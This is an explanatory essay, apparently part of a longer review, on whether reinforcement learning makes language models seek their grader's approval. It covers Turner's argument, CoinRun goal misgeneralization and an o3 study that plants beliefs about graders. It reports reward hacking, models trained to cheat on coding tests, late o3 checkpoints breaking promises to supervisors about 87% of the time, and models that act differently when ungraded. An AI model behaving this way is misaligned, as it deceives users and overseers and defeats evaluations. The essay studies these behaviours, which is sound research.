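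### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 Alex Turner challenged the assumption that reinforcement learning produces models whose goal is to get reward. He argued that reward only determines which computations training strengthens. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting away trash. Training might strengthen a rule such as "if something in the middle of the picture looks like trash, grab it". The rule doesn't mention reward, and a robot made up of many such rules could reliably put away trash without having reward as a goal. Eric Drexler had made a similar point briefly in 2019.

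Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner eventually finds the behaviour with the highest possible reward, but they assume that the learner keeps trying everything. Turner replied that if such theorems applied to us, our own learning could force us to become drug addicts. Someone who foresees what a drug would do can decline to try it, and then the pleasure never reinforces taking it.

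Critics answered that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Once a model understands its situation, trying to score highly should earn more than trying to do the task whenever the two differ, so training should favour it in the long run. Turner was right that reward isn't a model's goal by definition. He also predicted that reward would not become the main thing such models value for its own sake, but in 2022 neither he nor his critics had a way to test that.

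### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simpler test in the same year. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still handled the obstacles well, so it had kept its skill but was using it for the wrong purpose. They called this goal misgeneralization. Rohin Shah and colleagues collected more examples, including an agent that had learned to follow an expert player through a series of places in the right order. When they replaced the expert with a player who visited the places in the wrong order, the agent followed that player too, even though it was losing points.

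Anyone can observe goal misgeneralization without finding a search process or an objective inside the network. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. The name itself added little, since an earlier version of the CoinRun paper had reported the same kind of failure in 2021 as a lack of "objective robustness".

We still can't tell from the experiment whether the agent was aiming for the end of the level or just running to the right. Only levels that end on the left would distinguish the two.

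### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Testing whether a model aims at its grader's approval is harder. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader behave identically. We could put a conflicting grader preference in the prompt, but the answers are hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number but also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4. Other models thought such notes were a trap. One followed the user's request because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker can give either answer.

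The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs and looked at what else changed. They trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, which described, for example, a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code. Python treats single and double marks alike, so nothing else favours either choice. The documents never showed an AI model obeying the preference, because the trained model could then have simply imitated that behaviour.

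At first they taught the models one preference at a time, and this failed. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. So they set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. Then

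grader gap = share of double marks in the first copy − share of double marks in the second

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a gap of −40, and one that used double marks 90% of the time regardless of what it had read would have a gap of 0.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They used three features of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU regulation. The gaps between pairs of the other authorities changed much less. The researchers compared odds instead of percentages so that they could average features that start from different levels. On that scale, a rise from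 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later finds that it can't finish the task without it. The versions broke their promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
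|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly affected it. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because all of them made honesty more prominent. A second test, in which the model suffers for refusing to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

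### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for each copy. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the first, also based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for a third style feature, a compact way of building lists, was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap grew far less in the second, which was based on Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's impression that the second model had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

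These checks show that the measure responds to a preference deliberately instilled in a model, but they don't fully explain the trend in o3. Later versions may also have been better at absorbing the documents or applying what they had learned. The flat results when comparing users with leadership don't exclude this, because a model with no preference between them would show no gap however well it had learned what each wants. If the early version already slightly favoured the grader, better learning alone would have widened the gap. This is plausible because in some tests the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had been taught.

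Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and admit that an unnoticed difference between the documents may have favoured one authority. The main trend also comes from a single training run of a 2025 model, before the safety training that released models get.

The first reported replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), found no such trend in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. Model families may also differ in how readily they generalize such behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the GPT-OSS models generalize cheating from some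 coding problems to others much more readily than the Qwen 3 models do.

### Why a trait spreads during training

A theory of training should explain why reward-seeking grew in o3 and not in Olmo. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

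Suppose we have 1,000 rounds of training. If we use them all in one environment, a habit that suits that environment gets up to 1,000 rounds of practice. If we spread them over 100 environments, each local habit gets about ten, but the strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do it" can get practice in all of them. Spreading the training helps reward-seeking only if what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next. In the toy model, reward-seeking can overtake local habits if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start.

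Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for such changes, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a score s for the trait, such as 1 if the answer agrees with a hint from the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

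change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

as long as the score of a given answer stays the same. For example, suppose 40% of answers agree with the hint, and a training step makes these answers 1.2 times as likely on average. Afterwards 48% agree, and the covariance is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08.

The trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. If most hints are right, answers that agree with them are more often correct, so rewarding correct answers also strengthens agreement. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions in this way, varied how often the hints were right, and measured how easily a wrong hint swayed it. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

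That match is expected, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and so holds for any way of training. The experiment mainly shows that we can estimate the equation's terms from a sample of answers. We can't calculate ω until the training step is over, so the equation describes how a trait spread, and we need further assumptions to forecast which traits will spread.

Apollo Research has verified its decomposition in several training pipelines and models. The toy model's hypothesis about variety needs a more specific experiment, which would test for reward-seeking after each of two training runs that use the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments. The o3 results can't replace this experiment because they compare early and late stages of one run, so the later versions had more training of every kind.

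### What became of the earlier claims

The o3 results partly support both Turner and his critics. Reward does not automatically become what a model follows, since the early version followed the grader much less than the late one and Olmo showed no increase. But the critics expected training to push capable models towards the grader, and in o3 it apparently did. Turner's stronger prediction, that models won't mainly value reward for its own sake, is still open, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or needs it to protect some other aim. For the same reason, their measure doesn't test for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would also seek reward during training, and the danger would come from its reason for doing so.

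The results also limit a lesson people could draw from CoinRun, where putting the coin in different places during training stops a model from earning the reward by just running to the right. Varying the levels doesn't work on a model that aims at the grader's approval, because the grader approves of whatever it rewards in every level. A model that predicts the grader's judgment correctly therefore loses no reward. If the hypothesis from *Physics of RL* is right, more variety could even make the problem worse.

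The search-based definition of an optimizer is no longer needed to test for reward-seeking, because none of the tests with planted beliefs depends on whether o3 searches through plans or represents an objective explicitly.

### Reward-seeking and the six signs

The conclusion about variety is the best example of inferential work in this part of the field. It depends on the idea of a model that acts on beliefs about its grader, and it does not hold for a model that has only learned to run right. The measurement depends on the same idea, because without it there would be no reason to plant beliefs about graders in particular.

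The concept also separates cases that people often confuse. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, contrasts it with reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Some models do only one of these, while others do both or neither. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a grader. A model may also seek reward without hacking it, for example by considering faking its test results but doing the work properly because it decides a grader would probably notice.

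A model that behaves well to avoid a low grade is an odd case of reward-seeking, because most people wouldn't call honest work a symptom of anything. But researchers have a good reason to include it. Otherwise, the concept would leave out models that pass every safety test and then behave differently when there is no sign of grading. That would be a greater loss than MacDermott and colleagues would face by giving their cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score.

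The concept of reward-seeking has explained few findings so far. Højmark and colleagues mention their earlier finding that training against misbehaviour generalized worse when a model was more aware of its graders. That makes sense if the model learned only what graders punish, but the researchers already knew of such cases when they designed the concept.

There is little independent agreement on the concept yet. Redwood Research's impression of its two cheating models provides a little. The o3 experiments and the framework for training dynamics don't count as separate evidence, since Alexander Meinke worked on both. Agreement would mean more if someone worked out how Soubki and colleagues' equation relates to Trait Selection Decomposition, as anyone could do for Dedekind's and Cantor's numbers. Redwood also doubts that the category has the right boundaries. According to its *Fitness-Seekers*,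 a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the task at hand, but similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might care about being the version that its developers release, and would then do what the grader rewards only as long as that helped it get released.

Other researchers have adopted the method more successfully than the term "reward-seeking". vigji, who had not worked on the original experiment, repeated it on another model and published the code and data. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the toy model from *Physics of RL* to ask whether a change in training affects a model's actions or its motives. But Meinke wrote his explanation because he had met too many people who confused reward-seeking with reward-hacking, and his own wording is narrower than the definition in the study he co-authored. He describes a model that "actively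 reasons" about reward, whereas the study also counts one that acts on its beliefs without stating them.

The vocabulary may already be changing again. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, thinks the current language for describing models holds alignment research back and proposes the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside a model that influence what it does. Turner's rule for grabbing trash is an example. Betley hopes such terms will fit how training works better than "goal" does. They could if researchers find a way to measure a pattern's influence and to predict when training will increase it. Otherwise, "the model has a reward-seeking pattern" would be no more informative than "the model seeks reward".
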